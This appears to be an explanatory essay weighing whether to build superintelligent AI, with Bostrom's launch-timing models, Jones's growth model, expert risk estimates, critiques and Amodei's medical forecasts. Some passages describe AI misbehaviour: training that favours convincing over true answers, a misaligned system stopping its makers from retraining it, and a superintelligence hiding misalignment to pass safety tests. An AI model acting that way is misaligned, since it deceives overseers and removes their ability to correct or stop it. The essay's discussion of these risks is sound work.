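# Is Superintelligent AI Worth Building When Humans Can Grow and Have Descendants?

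## The choice and the terms needed to state it

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, but several of the largest technology companies are trying to. The debate about their efforts is partly technical, about whether such a system can be made safe, and partly ethical. People already learn, and some grow wiser. They invent medicines and tools, and have children who carry on after them and sometimes surpass them. The ethical debate starts from a question an ordinary person might ask: if all of this can continue, why risk losing it by making a mind that surpasses everybody?

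In January 2024, a writer who signs as H.F. asked much the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. H.F. asked why we shouldn't accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter-than-human AI seriously. Most people in that community who had discussed the subject with H.F. reportedly thought such a future second-rate or worse.

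People are publicly debating this choice in late 2026. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, had recently proved the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. Wang called the proof the greatest intellectual achievement in human history, and added a day later that the present path "is not inevitable". According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop. Common Dreams also notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative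 Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence in the United States.

An AI system may not do what its makers built it to do. Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions, and when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. Modern AI is made differently, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Engineers take a network of billions or trillions of numbers, set it a task, score the result, and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly to improve the score. Nobody writes down the system's aims, and nobody can reliably read them off the numbers afterwards. Training therefore produces a system that scored well in training, but that system may not share its makers' purposes. For example, if human raters reward an assistant for true answers, a false answer that they believe earns the same score as a true one, so training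 may favour whatever convinces them. What convinces people can differ from what is true when they cannot judge the answer well, and with a superintelligence that would be most of the time. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what humans want or ought to want. When a weak system turns out to be misaligned, its makers can notice and retrain it. A system that plans better than they do might stop them, because it could achieve almost any aim more easily if it were still running.

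In *The choice before us*, Aguirre compares the situation to ice-age Europe, where humans last shared the Earth with other minds that talked and made tools. The Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, at least partly because of us. The comparison is loose, since Neanderthals did not design their rivals, but it shows why people worry about being outclassed even by something that means them no harm.

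### Four options

People who argue about superintelligence generally defend one of four courses. Humanity could build it as soon as possible. It could build it later, once doing so is safer. It could rely on humans as they are and never build it. Or it could make humans far more capable and never build a separate superintelligence.

Few people say outright that superintelligence should be built as soon as possible. The companies more often treat the matter as settled. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* says that people will be using superintelligence within the next few years. It lists the defining questions of the age as who will have access to superintelligence and what they will direct it towards, but not whether to build it. Yet Wang, Meta's own AI chief, called it lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its safety remains to be worked out. Those who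 favour building it hope for cures for disease, an end to scarcity and discoveries that would otherwise take centuries, and many of them add that China will build it first if the United States holds back.

The philosopher most often placed in this camp is Nick Bostrom, whose models of risk and life expectancy often support moving quickly. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as arguing for accelerating AI and finds that abhorrent. The label needs qualifying, because Bostrom warns in a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out other important factors that must be considered before deciding which timeline is best overall.

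Building later has more varied supporters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence built on the current trajectory to kill everyone, yet they write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humanity should build one someday. Aguirre would prevent it for now and leave a later generation free to build it, provided that humanity as a whole decides to and has first acquired the science and institutions to do it safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The institute, a nonprofit, released it in October 2025 with signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and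 Prince Harry, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. More than 71,000 people have now signed, but they can't all be counted as wanting superintelligence eventually, because someone who thinks the two conditions will never be met can also sign sincerely.

Aguirre proposes that people use tool AI in the meantime, meaning AI that is limited in generality or autonomy and stays under human direction. In his view, the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. A program that beats every human at Go has superhuman intelligence at the game but lacks generality, so it does not pose this danger. Much of the dispute is about whether tool AI could deliver most of what people hope for from superintelligence, because if it could, people would give up much less by waiting.

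H.F. described the third course, never building superintelligent AI and staying as we are, more fully than the others. In that world, humans remain the dominant intelligent species on land for more than ten thousand years. AI never advances much beyond its early 2024 level, or governments ban further advances. Nobody pursues life extension beyond modest medical gains, and everyone dies within about a century of being born. H.F. soon stopped believing that permanently stalling technology was realistic, but that doesn't settle whether it would be desirable.

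The environmental writer Bill McKibben has held this view more steadily. According to The Nation's review *Germline Warfare*, his book *Enough* looks mainly at genetic engineering and urges people to be content without crossing into an engineered humanity. He later told Scientific American that artificial intelligence and heritable genetic engineering, like climate change, are threats to humanity. People can share much of this outlook without wanting to freeze technology. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* warns against attempts to transcend human nature and calls for AI to be "disarmed", but the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* stresses that the pope means keeping the technology from dominating people, and that the Church does not oppose technical progress.

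McKibben and the pope disagree here with defenders of the fourth course, who welcome human enhancement, which means raising human abilities beyond their present range by genetic, medical, electronic or other means. Kaarel Hänni, posting as kh (2026), in *kh's shortform*, would ban artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board) and raise human capabilities through biology, culture and education for at least the next hundred years, so "never" slightly overstates Hänni's position. Hänni sees more capable humans as a reason not to need superintelligence, but enhancement can also serve the second course. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, have suggested that genetically enhanced people should help humanity prepare to build superintelligence well, much later.

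### Three questions that people run together

If one person says superintelligence could cure Alzheimer's disease and another replies that it could kill us all, they have not yet disagreed, because they are addressing different questions. The first is talking about whether a safe superintelligence would be good to have, and the second about whether building superintelligence now, with today's methods and companies, is worth the risk. Both might also ask whether anyone should ever take that risk.

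Whether a safe superintelligence would be good and whether to risk building one are partly separate questions. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. A person could think a safe superintelligence would be the best thing that ever happened, refuse to build one at those odds, and gladly accept a risk of one in ten thousand. That is a coherent case for building later, though it depends on somebody using the time to reduce the risk. Another person could be just as enthusiastic but oppose ever building one, because they think nobody will be able to know that the risk has fallen. Evidence about the size of the risk is relevant to both people, but much less so to someone who thinks that even a safe superintelligence would be bad for us, perhaps because it would leave nothing for humans to achieve. Such a person has no reason to take any risk to get one, unless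 a rival is going to build one regardless and would do it worse.

"Safe" also has to mean more here than "aligned". Aguirre points out that many of the dangers would remain even if the alignment problem were completely solved. For example, a handful of companies could absorb most economic and political power, or a government might go to war rather than let an adversary build superintelligence first. A perfectly obedient system would also obey a tyrant. Asking whether a safe superintelligence would be good therefore means setting aside misuse, war and AI rebellion, and asking what human life would then be like. People would still disagree about which outcomes are bad, since successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AIs to replace humanity.

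### Whose good counts

Much of the disagreement about the gamble comes from an ethical disagreement unrelated to computers. Suppose an isolated village of 1,000 people has a medicine that would give each of them 40 more years of healthy life, but nobody who takes it can have children. The villagers must all take it or all refuse. If they refuse, 1,000 new people will be born in each of the next ten generations, and each will live 80 good years.

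On a person-affecting view, we judge outcomes by what they do for people who exist or will exist anyway. The villagers gain 40,000 years between them. The children who would have been born lose nothing, because they never exist if the village takes the medicine. Some villagers will grieve at being childless, but this counts only as a harm to them. Unless the grief outweighs 40 years of life, the village should take the medicine.

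On an impersonal view, we judge outcomes by the total good they contain, including the good in the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice. By that measure, the medicine adds 40,000 years of life but prevents 800,000, so the village should refuse it. Most people find both views somewhat compelling, which is partly why the choice about superintelligence is hard. Bostrom (2026) distinguishes the two views at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but works out only the person-affecting one.

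This distinction affects what counts as a catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what the future could be worth. A permanent world dictatorship would qualify even if billions of people lived under it, but the deaths of everyone now alive would not if they died one at a time and left descendants. Yet on a person-affecting view, those ordinary deaths are a very large part of what is at stake, and extinction is terrible only because of what it does to the people it kills. An impersonal view also counts the loss of the future after them, which can easily outweigh everything else. Neither view alone determines when to build superintelligent AI. Someone who cares most about the far future might still want to hurry if other dangers, such as engineered plagues, are growing in the meantime, while a healthy twenty-year-old who cares only about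 people now alive might prefer to wait.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superintelligence built by a certain method is equally likely to turn out well, worth 100 units of good, or badly, worth minus 80. Building now has an expected value of plus 10, so it is better than never building. But if ten years of research would reveal which outcome to expect, people could build only in the good case, for an expected value of 50. Waiting is then better as long as the delay itself loses less than the difference of 40 units. This argument assumes that a society can still build after waiting, but may be unable to undo building something it cannot control.

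It also assumes that holding off is possible. In 2026 chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI research, because society might need the option to buy time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the text. The request suggests that this option does not yet exist. Waiting would also affect some people more than others. If the delay lasts ten years, a person of eighty may never benefit.

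## What people alive today stand to gain and lose

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence could prevent those deaths, then each year without one, about 62 million people die who could have been saved. Bostrom uses this fact to make the strongest case for hurrying. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody does.

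The argument needs four premises:

1. If nobody builds a superintelligence, the people now alive will die, mostly within a few decades.
2. If a superintelligence works as intended, people will stay young and healthy and live many times longer.
3. If it fails, everyone dies at once.
4. The best choice is the one that gives people now alive the most years of good life on average.

The claim about medicine is a forecast, and it is separately disputed whether those gains require superintelligence. Assuming that failure would instantly kill everyone simplifies the calculation. The last premise is a moral claim, a version of the person-affecting view.

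Some critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence will still die. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who might live for several more months. Surgery could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeded, it would bring many healthy years. Staying at home adds only a little risk each day, but those risks accumulate. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die before the operation.

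The comparison with a surgical patient fits some people better than others. A man of eighty-five with a failing heart is in the patient's position, while a healthy child has perhaps seventy good years to lose. A heart surgeon can also estimate the odds of survival from thousands of earlier operations, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence. And because a patient who agrees to surgery risks only his own life, the comparison doesn't settle who could accept such a risk for everyone.

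### Launching now or never

The mortality hazard is the chance of dying per year. If it stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so someone with a 2.5% chance of dying each year can expect to live 40 more years. Bostrom uses 40 years as today's world average for remaining life expectancy, which he gets by subtracting the median age of a little over 30 from the global life expectancy of about 73.

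He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that constant rate, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

Call the hazard before launch m₀ and the hazard after a successful launch m₁, and let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Never launching then gives the average person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, since the dead get nothing. Launching gives more if

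x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If the choice is between 40 years and a chance of 1,400, with no improvement in the quality of life, the limit on acceptable risk is 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than 40.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone living for a thousand years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, people could still accept up to a 33% chance of extinction, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom adds that they could tolerate an even higher chance of a misaligned superintelligence, because it might not kill everybody.

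But this rule only compares launching today with never launching. Deciding how long to wait is harder. Someone who could launch at a 90% risk today or a 10% risk in twenty years would be foolish to launch today just because 90% is below the rule's 97% limit.

### How long to wait

Suppose safety research reduces the risk p at a constant proportional rate r. If r is 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to about 45% after one year and 18% after ten.

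Waiting has a cost, because people die in the meantime. At any moment, the average person has a yearly chance m₀ of dying before the launch and so losing a prospect worth (1 − p)/m₁ years. Waiting also has two benefits. The risk falls by r × p a year, which is worth r × p/m₁ years of life, and people get to live the extra year before the gamble. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the cost equals the benefits:

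m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁ = r × p/m₁ + 1

Multiplying through by m₁ and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below that level, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom reaches the same result in his first appendix by finding the launch date with the most expected life-years. If the risk starts at p₀, the best wait is (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

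Bostrom uses his formula for the average person, but it also applies to people with more or less time left. The calculations in this table are not his. They assume that risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | about a month |
| 40 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 70 | 12% | 14 years |
| 400 (if medicine slowed ageing) | 1.7% | 34 years |

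Bostrom gives 9.4 years for the average person. His figure differs slightly because he treats 10% as the fall over a whole year, which makes r about 0.105. One entry in his table looks like a mistake. It gives 14.3 years for a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives about 31.

The size of the benefit hardly affects these waits, because once it is very large, they depend mainly on people's chance of living to receive it. If a successful launch made people immortal, the average person's threshold would rise only from 19.4% to 20%.

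How long to wait before launching superintelligent AI depends heavily on the speed of safety research. With a 50% starting risk, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and zero if it falls by only 1%. A short wait is enough when research is very fast because most of the risk is soon gone, while very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting at all.

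The model's constant death rate makes waiting look deadlier than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. In the model, 2.5% do, more than three times as many, because people die at the same rate from the first day instead of mostly in old age. Using the real death rate lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%, and a risk that starts at 50% would take about 21 years to fall that far. But the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is shorter than that. On Bostrom's other assumptions, it is between nine and a half years, the model's result, and 21 years, which is still within many people's lifetimes.

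### Grandparents and grandchildren

The average hides a serious conflict of interest between old and young people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, a grandmother with ten years left to live does best with an almost immediate launch, while a grandchild with seventy years left does best with a launch in 14 years. The grandmother has only about a one in four chance of living that long.

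Many grandmothers would wait anyway for the child's sake. Bostrom accepts this but points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents and might want to hurry for their sake. He suggests that the two concerns roughly cancel out.

They cancel only if they are equally strong, and there is reason to doubt that. Plenty of grandparents would give up their own lives for a grandchild, and few would want the grandchild to do the same for them. In the model, the best compromise is to wait a little over four years if this grandmother's life-years and the grandchild's count equally, and more than seven if both of them give the grandchild's years double weight.

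Many people also think that policy should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

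That conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living well beyond that adds little. Someone who held this view would see less value in a 1,400-year life and would worry most about the young, who could lose their seventy years in a failed launch. Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

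He rejects the view, though, because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. If people of ninety had the health and prospects of people of twenty, why should their next year matter less? He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, even when they are ill, but weak evidence of how much anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

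### Impatience and caution

So far every year of life has counted the same, no matter when it comes or how many years came before it. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions. He applies a discount rate of 3%, so that each year counts 3% less than the one before. This favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring. He then supposes that life after a launch is twice as good, which favours launching sooner.

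Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Following estimates from health economics, he assumes that the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Someone with those preferences would take the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining lifespan by more than about 2.5.

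The table shows how long Bostrom finds it best to wait if the risk starts at 50%, depending on how quickly the risk falls. From the third row down, each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds another.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | launch now | launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 142.3 years |
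| Life also twice as good | 6.7 years | launch now | launch now |
| Caution as well | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes shift the best date in predictable directions without overturning the basic result. This holds if safety research makes decent progress, since the waits in the first column differ by less than five years, but not if progress is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, a modest discount rate changes the best choice from launching today to waiting 142 years, and doubling the quality of life changes it back. This instability is a weakness because nobody knows how quickly the risk is falling, or whether it is falling at all.

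Some of the paper's most startling results also disappear in its fuller models. With no safety progress, launching immediately is best in the simplest model even at a 95% risk. With the 3% discount rate, never launching is best at a risk of 50% or above, and with all three adjustments, never launching is best at 80%.

### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom doubts that safety research will advance at a steady pace. Researchers can study only weaker systems until there is one capable of becoming superintelligent. Once that system exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. So he models a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns.

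In one scenario, the system is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. Risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and by 25% over the following year, after which the decline slows again. If the risk starts at 50%, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, which is when the fast decline ends. If it starts at 95%, the best pause is five years.

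Bostrom finds that if people could also make the system arrive sooner, then in the 50% case they should do so, and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived. This is the source of his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The slogan depends heavily on the burst, sixteen months of fast progress that cut the risk nearly in half. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. If the risk instead starts at 50% and falls by a steady 5% a year, the basic formula gives a wait of almost nine years, so there is no reason to rush towards a system that will arrive in five.

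Safety tests could work better than a launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom imagines that nobody knows whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and that researchers test it each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Researchers then have reason to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly.

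The tests in this model are weak, but a more dangerous system always fails them more often. That may not hold for a superintelligence. In a comment on another essay, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, and he sees early signs of this awareness in present systems. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, the tests would be worthless, and worse than worthless if people trusted the results.

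Bostrom also warns that a real pause could go badly. Development might move to secret or military projects. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months apart, which is much too short for many of the cases above.

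### What riches are worth

Superintelligence might also make people enormously rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a different model from Bostrom's to study how much risk that would justify. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year that people use it. He estimates that at American incomes, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth, so the risk is worth taking. But people value their lives more as they grow richer, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

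When they reach that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. If money can instead raise well-being only up to a ceiling, Jones finds in his main example that they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case.

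In a second version, people face the whole extinction risk at once, as they do in Bostrom's models. With the same ceiling on well-being, Jones finds that 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite wealth would justify only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. A longer life is worth so much more than wealth here because the ceiling doesn't limit its value in the same way.

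In both models, someone who expects superintelligence to bring mainly wealth should accept very little risk if they share this view of money, while someone who expects it to end ageing could accept a great deal. The models measure slightly different things, however, because Jones counts the welfare of people born later as well as that of people alive now.

Jones also takes the danger as given, though growth itself might change it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress in general can lower total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies will pay more for safety. They make an exception for cases where the acceleration directly adds to the danger, and a race to build superintelligence may well be one.

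### How large the risk is

Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within a century. The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 14%.

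Some prominent people give higher figures. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, from December 2024, covers the next thirty years. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. That same year, Yudkowsky and Soares were nearly certain of disaster.

These figures must be adjusted before they are used in the formulas. Most are estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence by then. The formulas use the chance of catastrophe if someone does launch one, which must be higher. For example, if someone thinks extinction by 2100 is 10% likely and superintelligence by then is 50% likely, the implied risk from a launch is about 20%, assuming that only a superintelligence would kill everyone.

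Even so, nearly all of them fall far below 97%. If the risk starts at 25% and falls at 10% a year, the average person in Bostrom's basic model would wait only two and a half years. At today's actual death rate, the same person would wait up to 14 years. The estimates that clearly favour a long delay come from people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think a launch would probably kill everyone. For most others, the case for waiting has to depend on something these calculations leave out.

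### What the sums leave out

Häggström thinks Bostrom leaves out most of what people want. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to a thousand, they would call the question crazy rather than name a figure, even one as low as 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and thinks this paternalism is particularly bad when it may get them killed. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

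Häggström's guess is plausible, though no survey supports it, and people may dismiss the offer partly because they don't believe in the promised benefit. Patients do accept dangerous operations when the alternative is clearly worse. Still, a model of what is good for people should at least explain why so many would refuse.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, named some of the missing preferences in a reply to Bostrom on the discussion site LessWrong. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered, as he had argued in the paper, that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for parents is a reason not to. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had not written. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better,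 and noted that most people already use devices they don't understand.

The answer about the world not ending is a large concession, because many people now alive want humanity to go on after them, quite apart from what unborn people may be owed. A model that leaves out this wish treats universal death as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, similarly complained in the same discussion that by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. Strictly, the chance could not be too small, since a one in a thousand chance of living 1,400 years is worth only 1.4 years. But the reasoning would have justified a medieval king in using a potion that offered a 4% chance of such a life and a 96% chance of ending the human race.

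Another reader objected to adding up life-years across people. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. The 97% rule then applies equally to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. A 97% risk of killing everyone is arguably worse, because the plan is certain to leave survivors who can have descendants.

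Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery gives some people far longer lives than others. These points about the lottery are fair, but they also show that life expectancy alone can't settle the matter. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the deaths of 10% of the population, but Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

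The models also leave out fates worse than death. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it worried that powerful people might align a superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Even a small chance of this could matter. Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of killing everyone, a 6% chance of giving them 1,400 good years and a 4% chance of giving them 1,400 years as bad as the good ones are good. On average, the launch is worth 28 good years, less than the 40 they would have had without it. If the bad outcome were impossible, the average would be well above 40, even with the same 90% risk of death.

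Bostrom replies to many of these criticisms by saying that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He wanted to see what one plausible part of ethics implies, so that people could combine it with others. This is an ordinary way to do philosophy, but Häggström sees it as a way to disown reckless conclusions after publishing them. Habryka complained that some of the paper's most striking sentences, including the one that compares developing superintelligence to surgery rather than roulette, don't mention that they assume this view. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

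Caring even a little about anything beyond one's own lifespan can change the recommendation considerably. In an earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had already found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

In Bostrom's basic model, when launching superintelligent AI now carries a 50% risk of extinction, the average person does best if it is launched after nine and a half years, at a risk of 19%. This gives them a life expectancy of about 900 more years. Waiting twenty years lowers that to about 810 years and the risk to 7%. So someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy, for their grandchildren or so that humanity continues, could cut the chance of extinction by almost two-thirds.

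Better medicine would make waiting less risky for people alive today. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that, within five years, reduces age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait fifty years for safety research at about the risk of death they now face in ten. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would lengthen the best wait. He wrote that if people could become safe from both their own deaths and the collapse of civilization, even the person-affecting view would probably favour developing AI much more slowly.

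## Whether present-day problems need superintelligence

Better medicine would make it safer to wait for superintelligence, but many enthusiasts doubt that humans alone can improve medicine quickly enough. Some make a similar argument about climate change. In 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that AI would eventually make triumphs such as "fixing the climate" commonplace. The same year Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

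The argument behind such remarks is that a superintelligence could end disease, ageing, poverty and climate change, which do enormous harm, and that this justifies the risk of building one. The argument works only if nothing short of superintelligence would solve these problems in an acceptable time, a premise people seldom state. Malaria, for example, kills about 600,000 people a year. If a superintelligence ended it in 2035, and people would otherwise have ended it in 2040, the superintelligence would save about three million lives. That would be a huge benefit, but it comes from ending malaria five years sooner, and only that gain can be weighed against the risk.

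How long a wait for a cure is acceptable depends on who is waiting, because a delay of a few years can be fatal for someone who is already ill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei lost his father to hepatitis C only a few years before researchers developed drugs that cure about 95% of patients, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

### How fast biology could go

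The best-known forecast of what AI could do for medicine is in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a human. He calls this "powerful AI", and it would fit most people's idea of a superintelligence. He predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, it would make as much progress in biology as humans would have made in 50 to 100 years.

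Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

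Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because much of what slows science down has little to do with intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, and being cleverer would not give them the missing data. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and distrust hold back inventions that work, and nobody can get round the laws of physics. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one.

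The tenfold figure is a guess, as he says himself. If the clue in his CRISPR example was available for 25 years, a much more limited system that read papers and suggested connections to human biologists might have spotted it.

### What holds each problem back

Amodei thinks more intelligence could shorten clinical trials by producing better drugs. The average new cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it works. They find out sooner when a treatment works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. For cancer and Alzheimer's disease, then, a large part of the problem is a lack of ideas, and more intelligence should help.

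Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he thinks human science is on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace the death rate halves in 34 years and falls by nearly four-fifths in 75. Superintelligence could save a great many people in the meantime, but it would be speeding up progress that humans are already making.

For other diseases, the ideas exist but the money or organisation to use them is lacking. The World Health Organization estimated that hepatitis C still killed about 240,000 people in 2022, even though the drugs that came too late for Amodei's father had been available for years. Most people with the infection had never been diagnosed. A superintelligence might invent a cheaper test or plan a better campaign, but governments could save many of these people with the tests and drugs they already have.

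Ageing is the hardest problem to solve without superintelligence. Researchers don't know how to slow it much in humans, and directly testing whether a drug makes people live longer takes decades. Amodei hopes that reliable biological measures of ageing could shorten this. He guesses that AI could double the human lifespan to 150, and argues that this would continue the twentieth century's rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75. That rise is weak support because most of it came from preventing early deaths, especially of children, which doesn't show that old bodies can last much longer. He also cites more relevant evidence that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

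Amodei is less confident about poverty. Average income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he blames corruption and weak institutions for much of the difficulty. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century under human planners. If incomes per person in sub-Saharan Africa grew that fast, they would reach today's American level in about 38 years. In what Amodei calls a dream scenario, AI raises growth in poor countries to 20% a year, which would cut the time to 20 years. But governments would have to take the AI's advice, and he doubts they will, or should, hand over their economic policy to it.

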